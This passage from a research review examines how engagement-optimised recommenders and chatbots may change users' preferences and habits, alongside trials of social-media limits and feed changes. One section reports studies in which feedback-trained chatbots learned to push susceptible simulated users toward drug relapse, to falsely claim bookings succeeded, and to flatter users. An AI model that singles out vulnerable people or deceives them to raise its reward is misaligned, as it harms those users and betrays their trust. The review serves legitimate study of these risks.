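2. Assume a formula that links preferences to choices. Carroll and colleagues represent both preferences and items as lists of numbers, and the chance of choosing an item rises exponentially with how well the two match.
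3. Train a neural network to infer, from a user's history, the preferences that would best explain the next choice.
4. Simulate the new recommender. It offers items, the simulated user picks one, the pick joins the history, and the network estimates the user's preferences again.
5. Compare the result with "safe shifts", meaning changes that the designers trust.

They used two safe shifts. One assumes that the user's initial preferences stay the same. The other, which they call the natural shift, uses the preferences the user would develop with a feed of random items. To measure how far a new recommender moves a user from these safe preferences, they take the items the user chose under it and score them twice, by the user's current preferences and by the safe ones. A large gap means that the user now enjoys things they would otherwise not have cared for. Designers can then add the safe scores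 to the training reward, so that a system receives less reward for items the user likes only because it changed their preferences.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. Each row below scores the same chosen items in three ways:

| Training | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
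| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| RL with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

RL raised engagement by 31% over the myopic system by recommending items that had no value according to users' original tastes. The penalty largely corrected this. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting loss of engagement slight, which is fair relative to the myopic system, but engagement was 30% lower than with unpenalised RL, and few companies would accept that loss voluntarily.

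Calculating these scores requires users' true preferences, which no company knows. When Carroll and colleagues used the network for both training and scoring, the penalised system still scored higher than the unpenalised one. But the unpenalised system's estimated combined score was 7.17, more than double the true figure of 3.36. A company using this method would have picked the better system but underestimated how bad the other one was.

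### A recommender trained on return visits

The short-video company Kuaishou has used RL to bring users back sooner. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that chooses eight weights, each between 0 and 4, whenever the app requests more videos. It bases them on the user's age, gender, location and past behaviour, among other data. The weights apply to predictions of watch time, short views, long views, likes, follows, forwards, comments and visits to the creator's page. The app then shows the six videos with the highest weighted sums.

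Training mainly tries to minimise the time between leaving the app and opening it again, over many sessions. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.95 per session, a gap ten sessions ahead counts about 60% as much as the current one. Return times are hard to learn from because they arrive hours or days late and depend on weekends and events outside the app. The engineers therefore also rewarded watch time and interactions. They trained separate policies for very active and less active users so that the most active would not dominate the learning.

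In a live test, a newer way of tuning the weights had raised app openings by 0.45% after about 100 days compared with an older one, daily users by 0.2% and next-day retention by 0.053%. For someone who opened the app ten times a day, a 0.45% rise would mean one extra opening every 22 days.

Cai and colleagues treat retention as a sign of satisfaction, but a stronger habit would also bring people back sooner. Their test shows that RL can increase return visits on a real service, but they did not measure what users wanted or regretted, so it does not show whether RL did this by changing anyone's preferences.

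Kuaishou has continued this work. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that training on the long-run relationship between viewers and creators raised watch time on the company's short-video feed by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. In *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), adding a reinforcement learning reward to a newer recommender raised time spent in the main app by 0.26%.

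### Singling out susceptible people

The most direct evidence on whether an optimiser can find and exploit a vulnerable minority comes from chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In a therapy setting, users described temptations such as returning to drugs. Most were written to be independent-minded, but some were "gameable" and gave high ratings to a chatbot that encouraged them to give in. Background notes hinted that the gameable users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while advising the others properly. It also did this when the notes did not call anyone gullible.

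Safeguards helped only in some cases. In the therapy setting, adding safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of it. In another setting, a chatbot learned to tell customers that their bookings had gone through when its booking tool had failed. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data stopped the lies, but the chatbot began talking customers out of their trips instead. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) often showed no change.

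The training optimised only one or two conversational turns ahead, because training over more turns was unstable. A system can therefore single out susceptible people without long-term planning, as long as the data contain some sign of who they are and exploiting them increases the reward.

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained models with simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The models were given no sign of which users were these validation-seekers. The researchers tested the trained models on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, half of them by people whom the community had judged to be at fault. Each additional 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in training made the model more lenient with all users, and 3 to 4 points more likely to side with a poster who was at fault. When the model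 was shown users' goals during training, it was mostly lenient with validation-seekers alone, and sided with them at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault.

Targeting therefore seems to depend on what the system can observe. A feed can use years of viewing history, so it may have better clues than a chatbot reading a user's first message, but neither study tested a feed.

Real users sometimes reward behaviour that is bad for them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that flattered people and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to a combination of changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Small tests on users had looked good, but the company began a full rollback four days after the release began. *Who's in Charge?*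 (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for those that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand were severe cases. In separate user feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received thumbs-up ratings at above-average rates.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in three collections of human judgments about chatbot answers, people favoured the more agreeable answer only slightly, and often in cases where agreement was appropriate.

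The exact signal also affects what an optimiser learns. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot to earn "Love" reactions. In a live test, the most heavily trained version earned 28% more "Love" reactions, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship. But people often leave this reaction when a conversation ends, so the model began saying goodbye unprompted and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Rewarding approval had trained the model to end conversations, which would work against a company trying to lengthen sessions.

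None of these studies of real users showed a model singling out susceptible people. That result so far comes only from simulations.

### The assumed psychology

Every simulation includes a theory of how people change, and these theories conflict. In Krueger and colleagues' news recommender, an article on a topic makes readers more interested in that topic, whereas in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a right-wing article makes a left-wing reader more interested in left-wing articles. The same article would therefore have opposite effects on the same reader, and an RL system could learn to exploit either one. Carroll and colleagues assumed that people drift towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. They also made clicks more predictable for some tastes than others, choosing a setup in which RL would manipulate its users.

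Other assumptions lead to milder results. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, modelled people who know that a feed influences them and respond by consuming less. These users could prevent or limit unwanted changes to their opinions and still benefit from the service.

A simulation can therefore show that an algorithm will find and use a weakness if people have it, but not whether they have it or how large the effect would be. Simulators fitted to real logs, such as Xu and colleagues' AddictSim, replace some of the guesswork with data. However, logs record what people chose, not what they wanted, and a system that changes its users may push them into behaviour that the logs don't cover.

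### Manipulation and side effects

None of these papers describes anyone deliberately designing a feed to make people dependent. Kuaishou's engineers wanted people to come back sooner. If their system also changed users' tastes, that was a side effect of this objective.

Training reinforces a side effect that raises the reward, as polarisation did in Kasirzadeh and Evans's work. Users can also change without that incentive. Carroll and colleagues' myopic system, whose training gave no credit for future gains, still moved people away from their original tastes. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a well-meant sleep reminder ended up retraining the feed and making the platform more engaging.

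Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, the test is whether the same training would have led to the same recommendations if users could not change. A programmer can run that test in a simulation by keeping the simulated users from changing, but nobody can do that to real people. For a company, it may be more useful to ask what it knew, because keeping an objective is a decision once the company's own measurements show that the objective is changing people in ways they would reject.

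### Changing the objective

A penalty on preference shifts, like Carroll and colleagues', addresses the problem most directly. Its main weakness is that its baseline is the tastes users would develop on a random feed, which is an odd standard of what is natural. It would also penalise the system when a good recommendation leads someone to discover opera. The method also needs the correct formula linking preferences to choices.

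Designers could instead try to remove the incentive to change users. Krueger and colleagues rotated learners among copies of an environment, so that none stayed long enough to benefit from the changes it had made. This worked in their simple tests but not in the news recommender. Another idea is to reward a system for the engagement predicted by a fixed model of the user's tastes. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that a person who became interested in politics on their own would then keep getting a feed based on their old tastes.

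Users could also state what they want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models people who steer an engagement-driven algorithm by committing in advance to what they will engage with, but people with self-control problems find such commitments hard to keep. Telling the model directly may not be enough either. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the model's rate of siding with at-fault posters rose by 11 percentage points when they asked to be told if they were wrong, and by 13 when they made no request. Stated preferences probably need to count in the training reward to make much difference.

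After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. That should help against flattery that people enjoy at first but later regret. But a longer horizon also gives a system more time to benefit from changing its users. In the cookery example, recommending quarrels is the worse strategy over three clips but the better one over ten. Surveys don't fully solve this, because a viewer who has come to like quarrels can truthfully report being satisfied.

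A company could check whether its recommender changes users' tastes by keeping a small, randomly chosen group on a feed without the long-run training and comparing their tastes with those of other users after several months. This would measure the shift in real people without assuming how their minds work, although the company would still have to judge whether the change was bad.

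## Experiments that pay people to stop or limit their use

Researchers can't tell from usage logs alone whether people use an app out of habit or because they like it, or how much time they had planned to spend on it. To identify habit, researchers can pay a randomly chosen group to use the app less for a few weeks. Because the choice is random, the paid and unpaid groups are alike on average. Once the payments stop, neither group gives up money by using the app. If the paid group still uses it less, the weeks of lower use must have affected their later use.

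Researchers test for self-control problems by offering people optional limits on their future use, with no reward for accepting them. Cutting back in return for payment isn't enough to show such a problem, because people will give up some of almost anything they enjoy for enough money.

### The *Digital Addiction* experiment

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song used both methods in *Digital Addiction*. In spring 2020, they recruited participants through Facebook and Instagram ads that did not reveal that the study was about phones or social media. More than 3.2 million people saw the ads, about 26,000 clicked, and the final sample was 1,933 American adults with Android phones. Their average age was 34, and two-thirds had a college degree, compared with 30% of US adults.

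All participants installed Phone Dashboard, an app that recorded every five seconds which app was on the screen. The researchers tracked Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for an average of 153 minutes a day at the start.

A quarter of participants were offered a "bonus", which they learned about three weeks in advance. For three weeks, they could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the six apps, up to $150. In a separate random draw, 60% of participants received a "limit" feature, which let them set a daily time limit for each app, starting the next day. When the time ran out, the app closed. Some people could extend the limit at once, some had to wait up to 20 minutes, and some could not extend it at all. The surveys encouraged people to set limits that matched their stated ideal, but nobody earned anything for doing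 so.

The bonus cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, while it lasted. In the three weeks after the payments ended, the bonus group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others, and in the next three weeks 12 minutes less. This is good evidence of habit formation, but it doesn't show what the habit consists of. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song point out that online friendships may also have lapsed while people were using the apps less, which would give them less reason to return to their earlier use.

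The limit feature cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. About 89% of people with the feature set a limit low enough to affect them at some point, and 78% still had such a limit in the last three weeks. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, although about four in ten would give up nothing.

Participants who received neither treatment underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use. Participants therefore seem to have been aware of most but not all of their self-control problem.

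The experiment also tested Becker and Murphy's idea that addicts take their habits into account. Participants correctly predicted that the bonus would have lasting effects, but they mostly didn't act on that knowledge. A fully forward-looking person would have started cutting down before the payments began, to make the paid weeks easier. In the researchers' model, that early reduction would be 16 minutes a day. The actual reduction in the second half of the waiting period was about 2 minutes a day, too small to distinguish from chance.

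### From 22 minutes to 31%

The limits cut use by 22 minutes a day, but the researchers estimate that self-control problems account for 48 minutes a day. Most of the difference comes from habit.

The researchers start with how the bonus effect faded. The 19-minute gap after the payments was 0.34 times the 56-minute gap during them. If the habit carried over for only one three-week period, the next gap would have been 0.34 × 19, or about 6.5 minutes. It was 12 minutes, so the other 5.5 or so must have come directly from the paid weeks, which is 0.10 of the original 56. Each minute a day that someone cuts in one period therefore lowers use by 0.34 minutes a day in the next period and 0.10 in the one after. The researchers assume that the effect keeps shrinking at the same rate, to 0.03 and so on, for a total of about 0.49.

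The researchers next measure temptation by assuming that the limit feature removed all of it. The feature cut use by 24.3 minutes a day in the first three weeks, before habits had much time to adjust, so they take this reduction as the immediate effect of temptation.

Finally, they combine the two. If temptation disappeared for good, use would fall by 24.3 minutes. The weaker habit would then remove another 0.49 × 24.3, or about 12 minutes, and that reduction would weaken the habit further. In total, use would fall by

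24.3 × (1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + …) = 24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

which is 31% of the 153 minutes that people spent at the start.

The second step may make the estimate too low, because many people extended their limits when they ran out. If everyone had kept to them, the limits would have cut use by about 53 minutes a day across all apps. Most of the alternative assumptions the researchers tried also gave larger effects, as did weighting the sample to look more like the US adult population.

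The third step is more doubtful. If habit works as the model assumes, the effect of the limits should have grown as people's habits weakened, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the final week. The researchers suggest that motivation may have faded, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. Either explanation is possible, but about half of the 48 minutes depends on a process that did not appear in the limit group's behaviour. Unlike the measured 16% reduction, the 31% is a projection from a model that also assumes a straight-line response to price and ignores the effect of one person's use on another's.

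People with limits spent 12 more minutes a day on other phone apps, about half the time they had saved. The bonus caused no detectable shift to other apps. The researchers could not track computers or tablets directly, so they relied on people's own estimates.

The researchers also use the model to estimate the monetary cost of temptation. Paying people $2.50 an hour to cut their use reduced it by 56 minutes a day, so if use falls in proportion to the payment, about $1.09 an hour would reduce it by 24.3 minutes. On this basis, overuse costs the average person $4.62 over three weeks, close to the $4.20 that people would give up for the limits. In a 2026 policy brief, also called *Digital Addiction*, the researchers extrapolate this to a loss of about $20 billion a year for American social media users. They also cite estimates that a single platform can bring Americans between $50 billion and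 more than $300 billion a year in benefits, well above that loss.

Individuals differ widely from the average. According to the brief, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants, but more than 100 minutes for 13%. These are also model estimates, and they depend on how strictly people set their limits.

### Voluntary limits and short waits

Phones already had time-limit tools in 2020, but only about 5% of the people who answered the first survey used an app to limit their phone use, and the researchers excluded those people from the experiment. The *Digital Addiction* brief notes that existing tools are often buried in settings menus, and that Apple's Screen Time and Google's Digital Wellbeing usually let people override a limit immediately. The experiment's surveys instead guided people through choosing limits. The researchers expect that only offering the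 feature would have reduced use less, so an ordinary settings menu would probably achieve less than the experiment's 16% reduction.

Even a short delay may help. In the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025), 269 Danes aged 13 to 17 installed an app that interrupted them when they opened social media on their phones. It made one group wait six seconds each time. Another group had to enter how long they planned to stay, and got a reminder if they went over. A third group had to reflect on why they were opening social media, but only on every fifth visit.

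Over four weeks, use fell by 36% in the waiting group and 31% in the planning group, compared with the two weeks before. The reflection group's use barely changed. Every group received prompts, but the reflection group's steady use makes it less likely that the season, or knowing about the tracking, caused the other two drops.

A six-second wait reduced visits by 59%, while the average visit became 40% longer. Someone put off by six seconds probably had no strong reason to open the app, so many of the lost visits may have been automatic. Planning cut use by 36% among teenagers with low self-control and by 25% among those with high self-control. Participants' satisfaction with social media and their reported wellbeing stayed the same. The prompts covered only phones, so some of the use may have moved to other devices.

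### Deactivating Facebook and Instagram

Other trials paid people to leave a service completely. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They spent more time socialising with friends and family, and also more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news but were less politically polarised, and their wellbeing improved by 0.09 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread.)

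Once participants who had taken a break from Facebook were free to return, they used it much less than people who had not taken the break, and the reduction persisted. The payment they required to deactivate again also fell by 14%, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?*. Both results could mean that the break weakened a habit, or that some people had overestimated how much they would miss Facebook and learned otherwise by leaving it.

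*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial, run before the 2020 US presidential election. It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the service. The researchers offered 27% of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and the rest $25 to deactivate for only the first week, so the comparison measures the effect of five extra weeks. Paying both groups to deactivate also reduced the risk that people reported feeling better merely because they thought the researchers expected it.

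Some of the paper's authors worked for Meta, which owns both services. The academic authors were unpaid and had the final say over the analysis and text.

People who left Facebook improved by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, which would move a person from the 50th percentile to just above the 52nd. People who left Instagram improved by 0.041 standard deviations, which missed the study's threshold for statistical significance after adjustment for the many outcomes tested.

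Allcott and colleagues also applied standard non-experimental methods to the same people, comparing heavy users with light users and following individuals over time. The results were misleading, and sometimes the direction of the effect was wrong. This is a strong reason to prefer randomised trials to correlations between usage and mood.

The table compares these results with those from *Digital Addiction*. The minutes are averages for the weeks in which each group reduced its use before the surveys. The number of people for *Digital Addiction* covers the whole experiment.

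| Trial | People | Length | Minutes a day cut | Gain in wellbeing (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Digital Addiction*, bonus | 1,933 | 3 weeks | 56 | 0.09 |
| *Digital Addiction*, limits | 1,933 | up to 6 weeks | 24 | 0.04 |
| Facebook, 2018 | 1,637 | 4 weeks | 60 | 0.09 |
| Facebook, 2020 | 17,802 | 5 extra weeks | 37 | 0.060 |
| Instagram, 2020 | 13,480 | 5 extra weeks | 20 | 0.041 |

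The surveys asked somewhat different questions, so small differences between the rows mean little. In *Digital Addiction*, the gains came mainly from better concentration and less distraction, while happiness, depression and anxiety did not change significantly. The gain from limits was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

### Switching to other apps

In the 2020 trial, some participants let the researchers record which apps they used. People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it, but their total phone use fell by only 9 minutes because they spent about three-quarters of the saved time on other apps. Total phone use did not change significantly among people who left Instagram. The trial therefore mostly compared Facebook or Instagram with the apps people used instead, such as TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat.

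This makes the small gains harder to interpret. If most feeds affect people in similar ways, switching from one to another would help little, even if quitting them all would help a lot. But people in the 2018 trial reported doing more offline, and the gain was still only 0.09 standard deviations.

Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, made switching harder by blocking all internet access on participants' phones for a planned two weeks. McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone* reports that the four-week trial had 467 participants, with an average age of 32, who could still call, text and use the internet on a computer.

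The effects were much larger than in the deactivation trials. Castelo and colleagues report a standardised improvement of 0.56 in depressive symptoms, which they describe as larger than the average effect of antidepressants. They compare the improvement in attention to reversing ten years of age-related decline.

These comparisons need care because the 0.56 figure divides the average change by the spread of people's changes, which often gives a bigger number than dividing by the spread of their scores, as the deactivation trials did. Antidepressant trials also usually compare a drug with a placebo, and there is no placebo for losing mobile internet. Ferdinand, who summarised the trial, notes that participants knew it was about smartphone use, which may have affected how they behaved.

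Compliance was also poor. Progressive Charlestown (2025), a website that carried an account of the trial, reports that only 57% of participants installed the blocking app and about a quarter stayed offline for the full two weeks. Participants who kept the block on for at least ten days already had better mental health and attention than the others before the trial began. The trial is some evidence that a broader break helps more, but the effect size probably wouldn't hold for all smartphone users.

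### Volunteers and other users

Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited to the 2020 trial completed it. The study excluded anyone unwilling to leave Facebook for $25 a week. Some of those people may have been the most dependent users, while others may have relied on Facebook to run a business or keep in touch with family. People who already wanted to quit may have been especially keen to take part. Nobody knows the net effect of these biases. The researchers weighted the results to match ordinary users on measured traits such as education and past use, but could not adjust for unmeasured ones.

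The trials also had each person leave while their friends stayed. Leaving together might feel quite different, since nobody would miss out on what the others were doing.

### Small averages

The size of the benefit remains uncertain even when many trials are pooled. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combined ten randomised trials with 1,491 participants in total. Cutting down or quitting reduced depression symptoms by 0.25 standard deviations (plausible range 0.10 to 0.41) after a correction for unpublished results. The search for trials ended in September 2024, before the paper on mood in the 2020 election trial appeared. That paper's analysis covered about 21 times as many people as the ten trials combined and found much smaller gains, so including it would probably lower the average.

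PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health* describes another review, which found no improvement from abstaining. The two reviews may conflict less than they seem to, because in the analysis by May and colleagues, limiting use had about twice the effect of giving it up completely. Only the effect of limiting was statistically significant on its own. A total break also removes contact with friends, which might cancel some of the benefit. However, the difference between limiting and quitting could easily be due to chance.

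Weaker study designs can give more striking figures. In *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health*, Calvert, Cipriani and colleagues (2025) followed 373 young adults and reported that symptoms of depression fell by 24.8% after a one-week break. This was a cohort study, not a randomised trial, and people who sign up for a break when they feel bad may well feel better a week later anyway.

A small average effect could still include large effects on a few people. If one person in ten gained 0.6 standard deviations by leaving Facebook and nobody else gained anything, the average gain would be 0.06, the same as in the 2020 trial. A gain of 0.6 would be more than twice the average effect of psychological treatments in a review the researchers cite. The same average could also result from larger gains for some people and losses for others, such as those with few friends nearby.

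Comparing groups within the trials gives some evidence of larger effects on certain people, but none of the trials has identified a small group that suffers severe harm. In *Digital Addiction*, both treatments improved the combined survey score two to three times as much for people who began with above-average signs of addiction, or a stronger wish to cut down. In the 2020 trial, women aged 18 to 24 gained 0.111 standard deviations from leaving Instagram, more than twice the estimate for any other group. But the researchers had not planned that comparison, and the differences between the groups fell just short of statistical significance. Heavy users and people who started out unhappy did not gain significantly more than others.

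### A whole service at once

None of these experiments can isolate the effect of the recommender system. Someone who leaves Facebook loses their groups, event invitations and friends' photos as well as the ranked feed. A time limit on YouTube covers videos the person searched for as well as those the site recommended.

People can evidently struggle to limit their time online even without a recommender choosing what they see. In *Digital Addiction*, use of web browsers, which don't rank posts, fell more than use of any other tracked app except Facebook. Some participants may have been reading social media feeds in their browsers, but others may have been shopping or checking football scores.

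The experiment might also miss some effects of current recommenders, because TikTok was not among the six apps it tracked and short-video feeds have spread widely since 2020. To measure the added effect of ranking, researchers have to keep people on the same service and give some of them a different feed.

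## Experiments that change the feed or the interface

Researchers usually measure the effect of ranking by comparing the ranked feed with a reverse-chronological one, which shows the newest posts first, mostly from accounts the user follows. If people spend less time on the chronological feed, ranking probably accounts for some of the time they spend on the ranked one.

### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

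During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* that these users became less active and spent substantially less time on both services. Time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a review that grew out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms.

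So people kept about four-fifths of their Facebook time without the ranked feed, but ranking may have been responsible for more than the fifth they lost. They had used a ranked feed for years, and it may have built the habit of opening the app and helped them find the accounts they followed.

The 20% could also overstate the effect on total screen time. Fortune (2023) reported that users who lost the ranked feed spent more time on TikTok, YouTube and other sites. Some of the time that ranking adds on Facebook comes from its rivals, as in Ichihashi and Kim's model of competing platforms.

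Switching to a chronological feed also removes more than engagement predictions. Platforms use ranking to demote spam and unreliable sources, and the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram when a chronological feed replaced the ranked one. Some people may have left sooner because the feed had become worse, which has little to do with self-control.

Other tests suggest that the effect of ranking lasts. Cunningham and colleagues cite a group of Twitter users whom the company had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 and who saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. Several platforms at the workshop had run similar long experiments, in which the drop in use persisted for months or years.

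### Switching X's algorithm on and off

X lets people choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so researchers can study the effects of ranking without the company's help. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter were already using the chronological feed when the study began.

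Among those people, 82% of the group that switched to the ranked feed said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of the group that stayed on the chronological feed. A combined measure of engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one lowered engagement by only 0.06 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Neither switch had a significant effect on wellbeing.

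Gauthier and colleagues focused on politics, where they found a similar asymmetry. Turning the algorithm on moved people's views on several issues in a conservative direction, but turning it off did not move them back. The researchers think this is partly because the ranked feed led people to follow new accounts, which they kept following. By the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had not.

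The same process could affect engagement. Someone who leaves a ranked feed still follows accounts that the ranking helped them choose, so an experiment that turns ranking off may miss part of the ranking's effect. The evidence is weaker for engagement than for politics, because the plausible ranges for the two engagement effects overlap. People who had chosen a chronological feed may also react differently from everyone else.

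The timing of an experiment may also affect its result. In the model from *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a chronological feed lowers retweets by 1.5 per user on average but raises them in about a third of months. If real users behave this way, a seven-week trial could produce an unrepresentative result because of when it started.

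### Engagement and stated preferences

Extra time on a ranked feed would be less worrying if people said they preferred the posts it showed them. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether Twitter users did. They recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets that each person's ranked feed would have shown, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. The participants then rated the tweets in random order, saying for each one whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

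Users rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher, and for political tweets they rated the ranked selection 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's internal experiments had already found that the ranked feed increased time spent on the site, so the algorithm was much better at keeping people there than at finding tweets they said they wanted.

The ranked tweets also expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and made readers 0.27 standard deviations angrier. But they made readers slightly happier too. Strong feelings, whether pleasant or unpleasant, may hold attention.

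Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person had rated best out of about twenty. It contained less anger and less partisan hostility, but most of the reduction came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People may sincerely prefer a feed that matches their views.

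This simulation used tweets people had already rated, so it doesn't show how long they would have stayed on such a feed. Some survey respondents probably say they want less political quarrelling because it sounds better, and rating twenty tweets in a row is unlike scrolling while waiting in a queue. Still, if engagement were a good measure of what people want on reflection, the political tweets should not have scored worse.

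Alternative rankings have had fairly small effects on use in field trials. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) gave 9,386 people a browser extension that could rearrange their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds on a computer for up to six months. Five versions promoted content such as constructive posts or reliable news, mostly in the hope of reducing political hostility. On average, they cut active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but raised it by 0.32 on X. Participants reported slightly worse experiences, and their wellbeing did not change. The extension didn't affect phones, where participants could still see their normal feeds.

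Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month comparison of an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and a feed that gave less prominence to extremely prolific posters and toxic posts. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. This result and the small changes in time spent that Stray and colleagues measured suggest that platforms can make some changes to what they promote without losing many users. However, none of these alternative feeds was designed to help people stop scrolling.

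### The sleep-reminder experiment

In 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign against late-night viewing. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, most of them under 30 seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and they should go to bed. Luo, Yao and Zhang analysed the results in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*.

The platform's feed served a typical user about 400 videos a day. The user watched around 120 of them for at least five seconds and spent 1.8 hours in the app. From 29 April to 6 May, the platform changed the ranking for a randomly chosen 10% of users. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it scored the reminder clips as

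score = f(user, video, context) + b

where f is the usual ranking score and b is a fixed bonus whose size the platform kept secret. Once a reminder had appeared in someone's feed, the bonus stopped for that person. The other 90% of users kept the usual ranking. Luo, Yao and Zhang followed 200,000 people who had used the app on the first day, half from each group.

During the campaign, the group with the bonus used the app more than the control group did, by 14.75% between 1 and 5 a.m. and by 2.18% overall. For someone who spends 1.8 hours a day in the app, 2.18% is a little over two minutes a day.

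Only 18.5% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group, because many people never opened the app at night and the bonus did not guarantee that a reminder would appear. If the campaign affected only people who received a reminder, its effect on them was several times larger than the average effect across the group. On that assumption, the researchers estimate that people who got a reminder because of the bonus increased their night-time use by 93% and their total use by 13.5%.

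The effects continued after the bonus ended. The researchers calculated these differences by week:

| Weeks after the campaign | Night-time use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (campaign week) | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| 1 | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| 2 | +6.1% | +0.8% |
| 4 | +5.0% | +0.9% |
| 6 | +4.8% | +0.9% |
| 8 | +3.6% | no clear difference |

The evidence for a lasting rise in night-time use is strong. The rise in total use is less certain, because it was not statistically significant at the 5% level in three of the first six weeks after the campaign.

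### How a reminder could retrain a feed

Luo, Yao and Zhang's explanation is that if the system underestimates someone's interest in celebrity videos, it rarely shows them any, and so gets little data to correct the estimate. The campaign forced the system to show a celebrity clip. Some people watched it, and the system changed its recommendations in response.

In their model, θ is a person's real taste for a type of video and m is the system's current estimate of it, both between 0 and 1. New data would move the estimate by

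ω × |θ − m|

where ω is larger when the data are more informative. Updating has a cost, so the system acts only if this movement exceeds a threshold. Suppose that θ is 0.6, m is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.1. (These numbers are invented.) If ordinary browsing gives an ω of 0.1, the estimate would move by only 0.04 and the system leaves the feed alone. If the campaign raises ω to 0.5, the estimate moves by 0.2, to 0.4, and the person starts to get more of these videos. The feed keeps the new setting after the campaign, because the old estimate really was too low.

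The researchers tested several predictions of this explanation. As predicted, people who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign did not change their behaviour. The reminders also had no effect on watching live broadcasts, which the short-video ranking does not control. If the reminders had just made people fonder of the app, live viewing would probably have risen too.

The mix of videos also changed. In the campaign week, the share of recommendations going to games rose by 3.9% relative to the control group and the share going to anime rose by 2.2%, while the share going to books fell by 2.4%. Similar changes lasted through the next eight weeks. The categories that gained most tended to be those already common in the feeds of celebrity fans.

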